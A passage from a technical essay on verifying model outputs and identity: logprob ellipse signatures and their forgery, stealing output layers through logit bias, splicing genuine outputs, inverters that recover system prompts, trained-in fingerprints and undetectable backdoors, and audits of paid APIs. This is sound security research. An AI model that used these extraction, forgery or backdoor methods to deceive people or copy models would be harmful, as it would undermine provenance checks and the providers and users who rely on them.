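The first describes a plane in three-dimensional space, and the second picks out an ellipse on that plane. For example, the hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives logits of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4, which satisfy both. A model with a different $W$ would have a different plane and ellipse. In a real model, the "plane" has thousands of dimensions, in a space with one dimension for each of about 100,000 tokens.

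APIs return logprobs rather than logits. The logprobs at any step are the logits minus a common number, so subtracting the average from either list gives the same values, which also lie on an ellipse. Virtually all widely used language models have a final normalisation layer. Most add a tiny constant there to avoid dividing by zero, which puts the outputs very slightly inside the ellipse, but this effect shrinks as models grow.

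### Checking an output

The verifier centres the logprobs, undoes the output layer, the constant and the stretching, and measures the length of the resulting vector. If the length is 1, the output is on the ellipse. Suppose somebody claims that the tiny model produced logits of 1.2, 0.4 and 1.0. These numbers satisfy the first equation, but they would require a hidden state of (0.6, 0.4), whose length is 0.72, so the verifier rejects them.

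The calculation requires only $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, not the prompt or the rest of the model. A company could therefore let a trusted third party check outputs without giving it the whole model.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They first moved each model's outputs onto the plane of every other model, changing the probabilities as little as possible, so that only the ellipses distinguished the models. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The same was true when they compared the final version of Olmo 2 with the last checkpoint before it, a copy of the model saved during training.

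This is good evidence that two models won't match by accident, but we can learn little from it about deliberate forgery, because nobody in the test tried to put an output on another model's ellipse. The check also covers only the last layers, so a provider can round the parameters of all the earlier layers to fewer bits, one of the substitutions that worried Cai and colleagues, and still pass. Finlayson and colleagues expect such rounding to have no effect on the signature because providers generally leave the output layer alone.

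### Forging the linear signature

The plane alone can identify a model. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) took an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and found that it fitted that checkpoint's plane but not the planes of the checkpoints before and after it. They called the plane the model's image, and later work calls it a linear signature.

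Unfortunately, a customer can work out the plane from the API. Two outputs are enough for the tiny model. In general it takes $d$ outputs, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others, because every further output is then a weighted sum of those $d$. An attacker who doesn't know $d$ can find it by collecting outputs until new ones are weighted sums of those already collected.

The API doesn't even have to return complete lists of logprobs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, made do with two features that OpenAI offered at the time. One was the logprobs of the five most likely tokens. The other was logit bias, which lets a customer add a chosen number to the logits of particular tokens. The attack on a single prompt went like this:

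1. Find the token that the model favours, and use it as a reference.
2. Give four other tokens a bias large enough to lift them into the top five alongside the reference token.
3. Subtract the reference token's logprob from each of theirs, and then subtract the bias. The result is the difference between the original logits, since all logprobs at one step are logits minus the same number.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is done.

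Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover the whole output layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear change of coordinates. They estimated that doing the same to a version of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost up to $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

An attacker who knows the plane can forge the linear signature by combining genuine outputs in any proportions. The ellipse is harder to forge because it is curved. For example, the average of two different genuine outputs is still on the plane but falls inside the ellipse.

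### The cost of finding the ellipse

The obvious way to forge the ellipse is to collect genuine outputs and fit an ellipse to them. Once the attacker has found the plane, $d$ coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are enough to describe a point on it, and the ellipse has an equation of the form

$$\sum_{i \le j} Q_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \sum_i P_i\,x_i = 1$$

The attacker has to solve for $d(d+1)/2$ unknown coefficients $Q_{ij}$ and $d$ unknown coefficients $P_i$, or $d(d+3)/2$ in total. Each genuine output gives one equation, so the attacker needs about that many outputs. For the tiny model, that is five. With $d = 4{,}096$, it is 8,394,752, about 2,000 times as many as are needed for the plane.

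Each of these outputs must include around $d$ logprobs. If the API returns only a few at a time, the attacker has to send a number of queries proportional to $d$ for each output. The prompts also have to get longer so that there are enough distinct ones, and the total cost of the queries grows like $d^3 \log d$. The attacker then has to solve roughly $d^2/2$ equations, which takes time proportional to the cube of their number. That time therefore grows like $d^6$, so doubling $d$ makes this step take 64 times as long.

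Finlayson and colleagues estimated both costs for several models:

| Model | $d$ | Outputs needed | Cost of queries | Time to fit the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4,096 | 8.4 million | no estimate | 254 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 at most | 10.8 million | $150,699 | no estimate |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16,487,421 | 16,167 years |

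The query costs use OpenAI's prices on 16 September 2025, and the figure for Llama 3 70B assumes that it costs as much to query as GPT-4 Turbo. Both the prices and the models are now old. The fitting times are much less certain, and Finlayson and colleagues warn readers to treat them with caution. They timed their program on 64 CPUs with at most 256 dimensions and extrapolated to larger models. Going from 256 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies $d^6$ by about a billion. The estimate of four years for babbage-002 also looks too long. Scaling down from 254 years at 4,096 dimensions in proportion to $d^6$ gives about eight months at 1,536.

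A rival AI company or a government would have far more than 64 CPUs. For $d = 8{,}192$, $d^6$ is about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 20 times that many operations, at the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Memory may be the harder limit. The equations for $d = 4{,}096$ have about 70 trillion coefficients, or about 560 terabytes at eight bytes each. Finlayson and colleagues found that memory limits ruled out graphics chips for large enough models, and that approximate methods ruined the accuracy of the fit. An ordinary attacker therefore probably couldn't fit the ellipse of a large model, but I would not rely on the estimate of thousands of years against an attacker who could afford to train such a model.

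The attack works on a small scale. Finlayson and colleagues quite accurately recovered the ellipse of a language model with a million parameters and $d = 64$. A company could make this harder by adding random noise to its logprobs. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tried this on an artificial model and found that the error in the recovered output layer grew in proportion to the noise. But the verifier would then have to accept outputs further from the ellipse, which would make forgery easier.

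Khilar also explains why nobody has extended this kind of theft to the layers below. Many different settings of those layers' parameters produce exactly the same outputs, so nobody can tell from the outputs which setting the model has. This is reassuring for a company worried about its model being copied, but someone forging the signature needs only the last layers.

### The ellipse as a message authentication code

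Finlayson and colleagues compare their scheme to a message authentication code (MAC). The ellipse is the secret key, the logprobs are the message, and the tag is the logprobs' position, which is on the ellipse only if they are genuine. As with any MAC, anyone who can check an output can also forge one, here by picking any point on the sphere and applying the output layer to it.

An ordinary message authentication code (MAC) would be more secure, but the provider would have to adopt it, whereas the ellipse is already there. Zero-knowledge proofs would also give a much stronger guarantee, but running the model would then take far more computation.

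The ellipse falls short of a real MAC. Adding one bit to an ordinary key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, while adding almost no work for honest users. The difficulty of finding the ellipse grows only as a power of $d$, and increasing $d$ requires a larger model. Replacing a leaked ellipse is also awkward because the company has to alter the model's last layers.

A more basic problem is that a forger needs only one point on the ellipse, and nobody has proved that getting one requires finding the ellipse itself. For many models, getting one is very easy. If the ellipse is centred at zero, flipping the sign of every coordinate of a point on it gives another point on it. In the tiny model, the logits 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 satisfy both equations, and so do −1.2, −0.8 and −1.4. The centre is at zero whenever the last layers add no constant, and Carlini and colleagues reported in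 2024 that the open models with root-mean-square normalisation had no such constants. A forger can therefore take one genuine output from such a model, centre it, flip the signs, turn the result back into logprobs and pass the check.

This forgery is not very useful, because it gives the highest probabilities to the tokens that the model thought least likely. A verifier could easily add a rule to reject it. But it is an existential forgery of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues require a signature scheme to resist, and it takes a single query. Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker with too few outputs can't, in the worst case, find even one new point on the ellipse, but their argument only works if the attacker doesn't know the centre.

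It is an open question whether someone can easily forge an output that favours a token of their choice. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) say in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the earlier work showed only that the parameters are hard to forge, and that its claims about outputs were speculation. The best known method they report for finding the ellipse still takes about $d^3$ queries and close to $d^6$ time, so the published attacks don't seem to have improved much since 2025.

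### Splicing genuine outputs into a false text

A forger can also avoid the geometry altogether. The check shows that each set of logprobs came from the model, but not that the sets belong together. Finlayson and colleagues describe an attacker who saves genuine outputs, which all pass the check, and arranges them so that their top tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. Such outputs are easy to get. For example, the attacker can get one with "poison" as its top token by asking the model to repeat that word.

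Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider could give the verifier a database of everything the model has produced, though this would bring back the costly logs that watermarks were meant to make unnecessary.

The other answer relies on logprobs containing a lot of information about the text before them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that about $d$ logprobs are enough to recover the final hidden state, up to a linear change of coordinates. Researchers have trained models called inverters to reconstruct a prompt from such data. A verifier could run an inverter on the logprobs from the second half of a disputed text and check how likely the first half is, given the result. If the logprobs came from a request to repeat the word "poison", the inverter should find no trace of the paragraph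 that supposedly preceded them.

Finlayson and colleagues don't report testing this idea against someone who is trying to fool the inverter. Such a person could ask the model to repeat the whole false text and then leave that request out of the record. The logprobs would be genuine and in the right order, so the inverter would have to detect the missing instruction to expose the deception. Inverters also give companies a reason to hide logprobs, since customers can run an inverter on them to reconstruct a confidential system prompt (the instructions a company places before the user's own).

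### Which imitators the key can stop

The ellipse of an open model is not secret, because anyone can compute it from the published weights. This matters most when a provider claims to serve a large open model but runs a small one instead. The provider can take each output of the small model, find the hidden state that the large model's output layer would map closest to it, scale that state to length 1 and apply the layer. The result lies on the large model's ellipse, though the probabilities are somewhat distorted. The output layer of Llama 3 70B contains only about 1.5% of the model's parameters, so the provider still saves most of the cost of running the full model.

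A company that serves its own closed models has the same option, since it holds all their keys. The ellipse is therefore a defence against outsiders. It could expose someone who attributes invented logprobs to a company, or a reseller who bills for a closed model and serves something else. To catch the reseller, the customer would need logprobs from the reseller and someone with the ellipse to check them.

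### Fewer APIs return logprobs

The check also needs at least $d$ logprobs per token, or several thousand, which is far more than most APIs have ever returned. OpenAI returns at most 20. With fewer than $d$, the verifier sees only a projection of the ellipse, and genuine outputs can fall anywhere inside it, just as the shadow of a hollow ball is a filled disc. The verifier can still tell that a point outside the projection came from another model, but it can't tell whether a point inside is genuine.

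Customers could get the missing logprobs with logit bias, as Carlini and colleagues did, but this takes many queries per token. A provider could make checking easier by returning thousands of logprobs at once, but this would also help thieves, because the number of queries needed to find the ellipse would grow like $d^2 \log d$ instead of $d^3 \log d$.

In practice, providers have been moving in the opposite direction. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, they described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that offered logprobs, and then only for a handful of models. This overlooked Google, which had introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform that July, as Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced. Since then both companies seem to have cut back, though the evidence is mostly complaints from developers:

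- *OpenAI.* In early 2026, a developer could still get logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching off the models' reasoning, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the usual error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."
- *Google.* In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that logprobs suddenly stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another gets none from those two newer models but still gets them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

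Withholding logprobs doesn't fully protect the output layer. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers a small model's output layer, up to a linear change of coordinates, using only logit bias and the tokens the model chooses. An attacker can find the plane this way, but not the ellipse.

The 2026 paper on token rankings uses only the order in which the model ranks the tokens, from most to least likely, instead of logprobs. Any given output layer can't produce most orders. With seven tokens and $d = 3$, for example, one random matrix could produce only 352 of the 5,040 rankings. The rankings a real model can produce are such a tiny fraction of the total that two models will almost never share a complete one. In one test, a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made all 100 rankings impossible for the updated model.

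Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding an output layer that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. This result is stronger than theirs for the ellipse, but it concerns the hardest cases, and a typical model's rankings might be easier to fit. They also leave open whether someone could forge a single ranking without finding the whole layer. Reversing a genuine ranking always gives another that the layer can produce, for the same reason that flipping signs works on the ellipse.

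Complete rankings also reveal the output layer approximately, which the provider can avoid by returning only the top part of each ranking. Finlayson and colleagues suggest the top $d$ tokens as a cautious limit. In a test with one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the verifier needed the top 2,481 tokens to rule out a further-trained version of the same model. This is still more than 100 times OpenAI's limit of 20.

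## The case for secret test questions

Watermarks and the ellipse both put the evidence in a model's ordinary outputs. A verifier can instead keep a secret list of test questions, find out how the claimed model answers them, and send them to a service among other requests. This works on any service that returns text, even if it gives no logprobs and its operator does not want to be checked.

The main argument for secret test questions is that an operator who can't tell them from ordinary requests can't treat them differently, so the only sure way to pass is to run the genuine model for everyone. The secret also stays with the verifier until the test begins, whereas a watermark key leaves traces in every marked text, which an imitator can study for as long as they like.

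### Fingerprint pairs

In ownership disputes, the secret is usually a set of fingerprint pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the distinctive answer the owner's model gives to it.

Some pairs can be found without changing the model. *TRAP* (2024) takes a request for a random number, such as a string of three digits, and searches for a suffix that makes the reference model answer with a chosen number, such as 314. The search runs for 1,500 steps, three times as many as in the attack it is based on, so that the suffix fits this model too closely to work on others. Another model should still answer more or less at random, and would give 314 on average once in a thousand attempts if it chose all numbers equally often.

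Other pairs have to be trained in. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers. They gave 100 abstract images random labels, such as "automobile", and trained a classifier on them together with normal images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the classifier gave all 100 images their assigned labels, while an ordinary classifier did so for 7%. Its accuracy on normal pictures was 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary one. Neural networks have enough spare capacity to memorise a few absurd exceptions. Attackers were already using this capacity to plant backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger), and Adi and colleagues used it on the owner's behalf.

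A list of images with odd labels proves little by itself, because a false claimant could write it after running the images through somebody else's model. Adi and colleagues prevent this with dated commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The owner combines a secret with a random string to compute a short value, and publishes the value. Nobody can work out the secret from it (the commitment is hiding), and the owner can't later find a different secret that fits it (the commitment is binding). The whole procedure has four steps:

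1. The owner picks the images and labels at random and publishes a commitment to each one in a place that records the date, such as a blockchain.
2. The owner trains the pairs into the model.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives a judge the images, the labels and the random strings.
4. The judge checks that they fit the commitments, that the labels really are wrong, and that the suspect model gives nearly all of them.

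A claimant who has to commit before seeing the model can only guess its answers. With ten classes, a random guess is right about one time in ten, so the claimant has almost no chance of guessing nearly all of 100 labels correctly. The proof assumes that a claimant can't predict a model's mistakes in advance, and Liu and colleagues broke that assumption with their distorted images.

Owners of language models use a similar list. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the owner keeps a private set of prompts, each with the model's normal answer and a different target answer. The owner claims ownership of a suspect model if the share of its answers that match the targets reaches a preset threshold.

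### Chain & Hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, object that earlier schemes used arbitrary pairs. In their own scheme, Chain & Hash, a public formula fixes the answer to each question. They designed it to meet five requirements:

- *Transparency.* The fingerprint doesn't make the model noticeably worse, and it is hard to detect.
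- *Efficiency.* The owner can check a suspect model with few queries.
- *Persistence.* The fingerprint still works when somebody changes how the model is used, for example with a system prompt that tells it to talk like a pirate.
- *Robustness.* It also survives changes to the model itself, such as further training or rounding of the weights.
- *Unforgeability.* Nobody can make up a valid fingerprint for a model after observing its outputs.

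The owner begins with a set of questions, usually ten. These can be strings of random tokens, which a model memorises easily but a thief can filter out, or natural questions about rare subjects, which are harder to spot. The owner then lists 256 answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".

A cryptographic hash function matches answers to questions. It works much like a pseudorandom function but has no key, so anyone can recompute the number it gives. For question $q_i$, the owner computes

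$$j_i = \text{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

where $Q$ is the whole set of questions, $R$ is the list of answers, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. The model then has to learn to respond to $q_i$ with answer number $j_i$ on the list.

The hash includes $Q$ to stop a false claimant from collecting matches one at a time. If the hash covered only the question itself, the claimant could put thousands of questions to somebody else's model and keep those whose answers happened to agree with the hash. If one in 256 did, about 2,560 questions would yield ten matches. With $Q$ in the hash, replacing one question changes the required answers to all the others. Including $R$ prevents a similar trick, in which the claimant asks ten questions first and then arranges the list so that the model's answers are in the right positions.

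To train the pairs into the model, Russinovich and colleagues surround the questions with random tokens and combine them with many system prompts, so that the model learns to give the fingerprint answer in any setting. They also penalise the model for departing from its original answers to other questions. In tests on four open models with up to 13 billion parameters, the probability of the required answer rose from less than 0.1% to between 94% and 100%. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, but one model's score on school mathematics problems fell by about 6%.

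Without the varied system prompts, an instruction to talk like a pirate defeated the fingerprint on every model tested. Adding them kept the fingerprint's strength above 99% for the random questions under all seven hostile system prompts, and at about 83% on average for the natural questions. The fingerprints withstood paraphrasing less well, and only two of the ten survived when GPT-4o reworded everything the model wrote.

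### The odds of a chance match

Suppose that a model has never seen the pairs and has a 1 in 256 chance of giving the required answer to each question. The chance that it gets all ten right is

$$\left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{10} = \left(2^{-8}\right)^{10} = 2^{-80}$$

or about one in a million billion billion. This figure depends on three assumptions, and the scheme as published doesn't satisfy all of them.

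Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if two of the ten answers match, rather than requiring all ten, because a thief's retraining or paraphrasing may destroy the rest. If an innocent model has a 1 in 256 chance of matching each answer, it would pass this test about once in 1,500 times.

The figure also assumes that the matches are independent and that 1 in 256 is the right rate for each. The true rate is probably lower, since a model's answers aren't limited to the list. Russinovich and colleagues measured a rate of less than one in a thousand for models without the fingerprint. Using one in a thousand, they calculate a false-positive rate of about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000.

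Finally, it assumes that the claimant gets only one attempt. The claimant supplies both the questions and the list of answers, and could write them after seeing the model. They could ask ten questions, put the model's real answers on the list, then reshuffle the list and recompute the hashes until enough answers match. Getting all ten to match would take around $2^{80}$ reshuffles, which is infeasible. Getting two to match would take about 1,500, which a laptop could do in about a second. Russinovich and colleagues describe forgery without retraining the model as infeasible, but this seems true only if the judge demands many more than two matches. A dated commitment to both lists, like the one Adi and colleagues require, would also solve the problem.

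### Testing a paid service

A customer who distrusts a provider can't train anything into the provider's model, but can send it secret prompts and compare its answers with those of the genuine model. The customer needs a trusted source of genuine answers, such as a local copy of an open model or the developer's API.

The comparison is a statistical test, whose null hypothesis is the definition of an honest provider that Cai and colleagues give:

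$$H_0:\; P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ that the auditor may draw}$$

The auditor rejects this hypothesis only if the observed answers would be very unlikely under it. The significance level, often 5%, is the false-positive rate the auditor will tolerate. The power of the test is the probability that it catches a real substitution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a practical audit in *Model Equality Testing*. In their main set-up, the auditor draws 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages, then collects an average of ten continuations per passage from the service and as many from the reference model. The auditor can keep the choice of passages secret until the audit.

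### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare the two collections of answers, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, which is a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference model, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, then

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

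where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The MMD is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The genuine model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while a cheaper substitute answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Two genuine answers agree with probability 0.5, two answers from the substitute with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5. The MMD is therefore $0.5 + 0.82 - 1 = 0.32$. If the service ran the genuine model, the MMD would be $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$.

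An MMD estimated from a few hundred answers is rarely exactly zero, even for an honest service. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, compute the MMD between the groups, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If the service is honest, the real split is no different from a random one. If only 20 of the 1,000 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.02, and an auditor working at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis.

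Long answers rarely match word for word, so a kernel based on identical answers would register almost no matches. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token, a measure related to the Hamming distance. This works well with small samples, but it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model produces "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another produces "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, each word has the same probability at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in real text.

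At the 5% significance level, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or a watermark. It detected every swap between two different models in a pool of 13, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters. An audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints in 2024, and 11 failed.

Newer tests use much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. With 250 requests spread over five questions, they detected most cases in which one of 16 models had been completely replaced by another. The requests cost an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*,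 measured single-token answers from 165 models. With about a hundred queries, his test's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both just under 11%. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools that a model chooses to use. Since the choices come from a short list, an exact-match kernel is practical there, and given enough samples it can detect any difference between two distributions of choices.

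### Honest providers with different settings

The null hypothesis above is stricter than most auditors would want. An honest provider may set a different temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), discourage repetition, or add its own system prompt. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes like these could make the genuine model fail their test. They point out that a rejection alone doesn't show that the provider substituted the model.

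*API-TAIL* (2026) therefore uses a composite null hypothesis, under which a provider is honest if its answers could have come from the advertised model under any of a range of legitimate settings. This protects honest providers but makes cheating harder to detect. After calibration on 16 to 19 such settings, neither an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test nor the rank-based uniformity test had any power to detect a provider that substituted another model on 10% of 200 requests. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the rank-based test sorts one answer from the API together with about 100 from a local copy, according to how highly the local model ranks their tokens. If the provider is honest, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order.

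Partial substitution was hard to detect even without the broader hypothesis. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with those from a copy whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged an honest provider.

*API-TAIL* proposes a method based on the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are improbable under the advertised model at any temperature. The auditor scores each answer by how much more improbable it is than a typical one, measured in standard deviations, then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero and counts the answers that still score above 3.

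On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to compute the scores, so an outsider can't use this test on closed models.

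### Each question loses value once asked

A company can check a million texts with the same watermark key without showing it to anyone, but a verifier has to send a test question to the party under suspicion. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) conclude that an owner must assume, in the worst case, that a fingerprint is public and useless after a single test, since a host can filter out a question it knows. *iSeal* (2025) points out that an owner who goes to court may have to show a question-and-answer pair openly, even to the thief.

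Adi and colleagues noted in 2018 that a thief can retrain the model on the revealed images once the judge has opened the envelopes. They suggest preparing several sets and revealing one at a time. Because the images and labels are random, the used sets reveal nothing about the others. But a model can learn only a limited number of these random labels before it becomes less accurate. They also sketch an interactive proof that would allow any number of checks without revealing the images, though in their description the checker also has the suspect model.

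Nasery and colleagues tried to train many more secret questions into a model. Earlier methods could add at most a few hundred natural-looking questions before the model got noticeably worse, because the answers were random words that didn't fit the context. Nasery and colleagues chose less unusual answers. For each question, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones that together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. They trained 24,576 question-answer pairs into Llama-3.1-8B this way without a significant loss of performance.

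The drawback is that each match is weaker evidence, since an unrelated model might also favour one of those three tokens. Nasery and colleagues allow for a chance of up to one in three per question. If the owner asks $M$ questions and claims the model when more than $m$ answers match, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{3}\right)^2\right)$$

With 100 questions and a threshold of 60 matches, this probability is less than one in a million. 24,576 pairs are enough for about 245 such tests. A thief who retrains the model would reduce that number. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 pairs and then trained the model on a common set of instructions, a little over 60% of the pairs survived.

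Another option is to spread the secret across many answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its answers to ordinary questions in a particular field according to private templates. Each answer reveals only one example of the pattern, but the scheme has no defence yet if the templates leak.

In theory, the supply of secret questions could be unlimited. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can have a hidden behaviour triggered only by inputs containing a valid digital signature, so seeing many such inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models.

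Auditors of paid services can replace their questions more easily than owners can, because they don't have to train anything into the model. An auditor who takes questions from Wikipedia passages will never run out. But every new question needs new answers from the reference model. The very low cost that Miao and colleagues report depends on reusing stored reference answers, which means asking the same five questions in every audit. A reseller that learned those questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

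## The case for signatures that anyone can check

Only someone who holds the secret can check a keyed watermark, an ellipse or a list of secret questions, so everyone else has to take their word for the result. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of why this is a problem. Someone who wants to know whether an AI wrote the summary of their medical record may not want to show it to the company that holds the key. A court can't reasonably ask a company accused of generating a harmful text whether the text carries the company's own watermark.

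Publishing the key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone forge the mark. Many cryptographers therefore think model verification should use digital signatures, where the company publishes the key for checking and keeps only the signing key secret. A forger then gains nothing by querying the checker repeatedly.

One early attempt, *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), used one neural network to mark the text and another to detect the mark, and published only the detector. Its security depends on the marking network being hard to work out from the detector, and nobody has proved that it is. Fairoze and colleagues wanted a proof, so they embedded a digital signature in the text.

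### Writing a signature into a text

Their software works with blocks of 16 or 32 characters:

1. The model writes an opening block in the normal way.
2. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the private key. The signature is a string of 328 bits.
3. It adds some redundancy, so that a reader can correct a few wrong bits, and then masks the string with a second hash of the opening to make it look random.
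4. The model writes the next block, and the software hashes that block to a single bit. If this equals the first bit of the masked signature, the block stays. If not, the software throws it away and the model tries again.
5. The software does the same for every remaining bit.

A verifier recomputes the hashes, removes the mask, corrects any errors and checks the signature with the public key, all without needing a secret.

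A 328-bit signature takes 328 blocks of 16 characters each, which is about 5,200 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Each block needs two attempts on average, so the model writes about twice as much text as the software keeps. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, Fairoze and colleagues checked a text in about a hundredth of a second, using software that was given the signature's starting position. They also had GPT-4 Turbo grade 250 completions from each version of the model, and the marked and unmarked ones scored about the same. The grades varied so widely that this comparison could have revealed only a large loss of quality.

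The redundancy handles predictable passages. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", a model will almost certainly write "Rex". If "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the software could keep discarding it and getting the same word back forever. With redundancy, it can accept a few wrong bits and continue.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that their scheme is unforgeable, but in a narrow sense. They count a text as a forgery only if it shares no stretch as long as the opening block with any genuine text. The signature covers only the opening, and the hash functions are public, so a forger can take one genuine text, keep its first 16 characters and the signature on them, and run steps 4 and 5 with their own model. This produces a new text of several thousand characters that passes the check, and the proof doesn't rule it out. Signing a longer opening would make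 this harder, and Fairoze and colleagues say their construction allows it.

### Pseudorandom codes

In this scheme, changing one character in nearly any block can corrupt the rest of the signature, because each hash also depends on the blocks before it. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a more robust way to hide bits in text.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some damage. The simplest one repeats every bit three times, so that 010 becomes 000111000, and the reader takes a majority vote within each group of three. But anyone can see this pattern, and a model that followed it would write visibly odd text. The codewords of a pseudorandom code look like random bits to anyone without the key, no matter how many codewords they collect.

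To hide a codeword in a text, the software treats the text as a string of bits and lets each bit of the codeword influence one bit of the text. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 0 at that position, the software writes 0. If it has a 1, the software writes 1 with 60% probability. Half of the codeword's bits are ones, so the text still gets a 1 30% of the time. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, the text copies the codeword's bit, and if the model gives either one a 100% chance, the codeword has no effect. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, which the detector can decode without the prompt or the model.

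The key is a long list of small sets of positions. The software starts from a string in which every set contains an even number of ones, then flips some of the bits at random. The detector counts how many sets in a text have an even number of ones. In unmarked text, about half do. If each set has five positions and the random flips, the embedding and later edits together change 20% of the bits, the share is about 54%. With 10,000 sets, that is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. An outsider without the list would have to find these patterns in noisy data. Cryptographers have long believed this to be infeasible, an assumption called learning parity with noise.

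In the public-key version of pseudorandom codes, anyone can write a codeword but only the key holder can read it, which is the reverse of what a publicly checkable signature requires. Christ and Gunn therefore use the code to carry an ordinary digital signature. The software signs the response so far, encodes the signature in a codeword, and lets the codeword influence the text that follows. Someone who could produce a codeword would still need the private signing key to put a valid signature in it.

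### Edits that keep the mark

Even when a robust code carries the signature, editing the signed passage makes verification fail. If someone corrects a typo, the verifier can still decode the signature, but it no longer matches the text. Watermark designers usually try to prevent this, because people edit what they copy.

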